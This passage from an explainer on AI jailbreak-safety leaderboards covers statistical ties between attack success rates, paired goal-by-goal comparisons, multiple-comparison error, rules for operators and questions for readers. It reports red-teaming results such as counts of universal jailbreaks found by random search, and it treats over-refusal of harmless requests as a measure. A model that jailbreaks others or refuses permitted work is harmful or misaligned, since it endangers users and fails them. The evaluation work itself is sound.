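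A third board, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks models differently again. It combines security and performance measures, and places Grok 4.7 High third with a score of 93.31, behind two Claude models. FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 the easiest to break of the four models it tested. The newer Grok may be safer, but the difference in measures could also explain its rank.

### When two systems are tied

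A leaderboard sorted by score gives every system a separate place, even if chance could easily have reversed the order. Suppose four systems face the same 200 goals, with one try at each:

| System | Successful attacks | ASR | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% | 1 to 2 |
| B | 18 | 9% | 5.8% to 13.8% | 1 to 3 |
| C | 28 | 14% | 9.9% to 19.5% | 2 to 3 |
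| D | 60 | 30% | 24.1% to 36.7% | 4 |

The intervals for A and C overlap slightly, but overlap alone doesn't make two systems tied. The right test looks at the difference. Between A and C it is eight percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.14 × 0.86/200) ≈ 0.030,

so its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 14 points. Zero is outside this range, and A is clearly better than C. The difference between A and B is three points, with an interval from about −2 to 8, so those two are tied. B and C are also tied.

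A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems that are clearly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus the number that are clearly worse. A can tie with B, and B with C, even when A and C are not tied. Giving each system a range of ranks shows this difference, which labelling all three "joint first" would hide.

The maintainer can often separate systems better by comparing them goal by goal, because they all faced the same goals. If the 12 goals achieved against A are all among the 18 achieved against B, then six goals separate the systems and all six favour A. If the systems were equally good, the chance of all six favouring the same one would be 2 × 0.5^6, or about 3%. If the two sets of goals don't overlap at all, 18 goals favour A and 12 favour B, which could easily be chance. The totals are the same in both cases, so the maintainer needs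 the results for each goal to tell them apart.

When a leaderboard compares many systems, some differences will look significant by chance. The 54 models on Gray Swan's chemical weapons test form 1,431 pairs. If all the models were equally safe and each pair had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 72 pairs would seem to differ. Large leaderboards therefore need a stricter threshold for treating two models as different.

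Despite these problems, FAR.AI's results support a clear order, with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first, Gemini 3.1 Pro third and Grok 4.5 fourth. Random search produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 on Gemini. The intervals for the share of combinations that were universal jailbreaks are about 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini. Many combinations share techniques, so the true intervals are somewhat wider, but probably not by enough to change the order.

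### Rules for operators

- Run every ranked test yourself with the same harness, and keep results copied from papers in a separate, unranked table.
- Test the version that customers can use, and rerun a sample after its release to check that it behaves the same way.
- Register each run before it starts and publish the result, including for private versions. Singh and colleagues propose a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time for each company.
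- Give all developers the same access to trial runs, advance results and test material, and publish who received what.
- Don't rank systems if the judge isn't accurate enough to separate them. MLCommons published no leaderboard for version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark and said that the judge's error rates were not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.
- Show a range of ranks, and give the number of trials and an upper limit next to every zero.
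- Put over-refusal beside the safety score. The FORTRESS board by Knight and colleagues ranks models by how much risky content they produce and shows in brackets how often they refuse harmless requests.
- Keep jailbreaks, prompt injections and other kinds of misbehaviour in separate rankings.
- List every system you remove, with the date and reason. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, while its official list of retired models had only 47.
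- Publish who pays for the board and which of the ranked companies are customers.

### Questions for readers

- Does the ranked version match the one I would use, including its filters and settings?
- Did the operator run the test, or did the developer supply the result?
- Could the developer have tested several versions and shown only the best?
- Is the user the attacker or the victim in this test, and which of the two worries me?
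- How many attempts does the attacker get, and do the attacks adapt to the system?
- What counts as a success, and how often does the judge get it wrong on *this* system?
- Is the gap between two systems larger than chance would explain?
- If no attack succeeded, how many did the operator try, and what kinds did it leave out?
- How often does the system refuse harmless requests?
- When did the operator last run the test, and has the system or the list of attacks changed since?
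- Does the operator sell anything to the companies it ranks?
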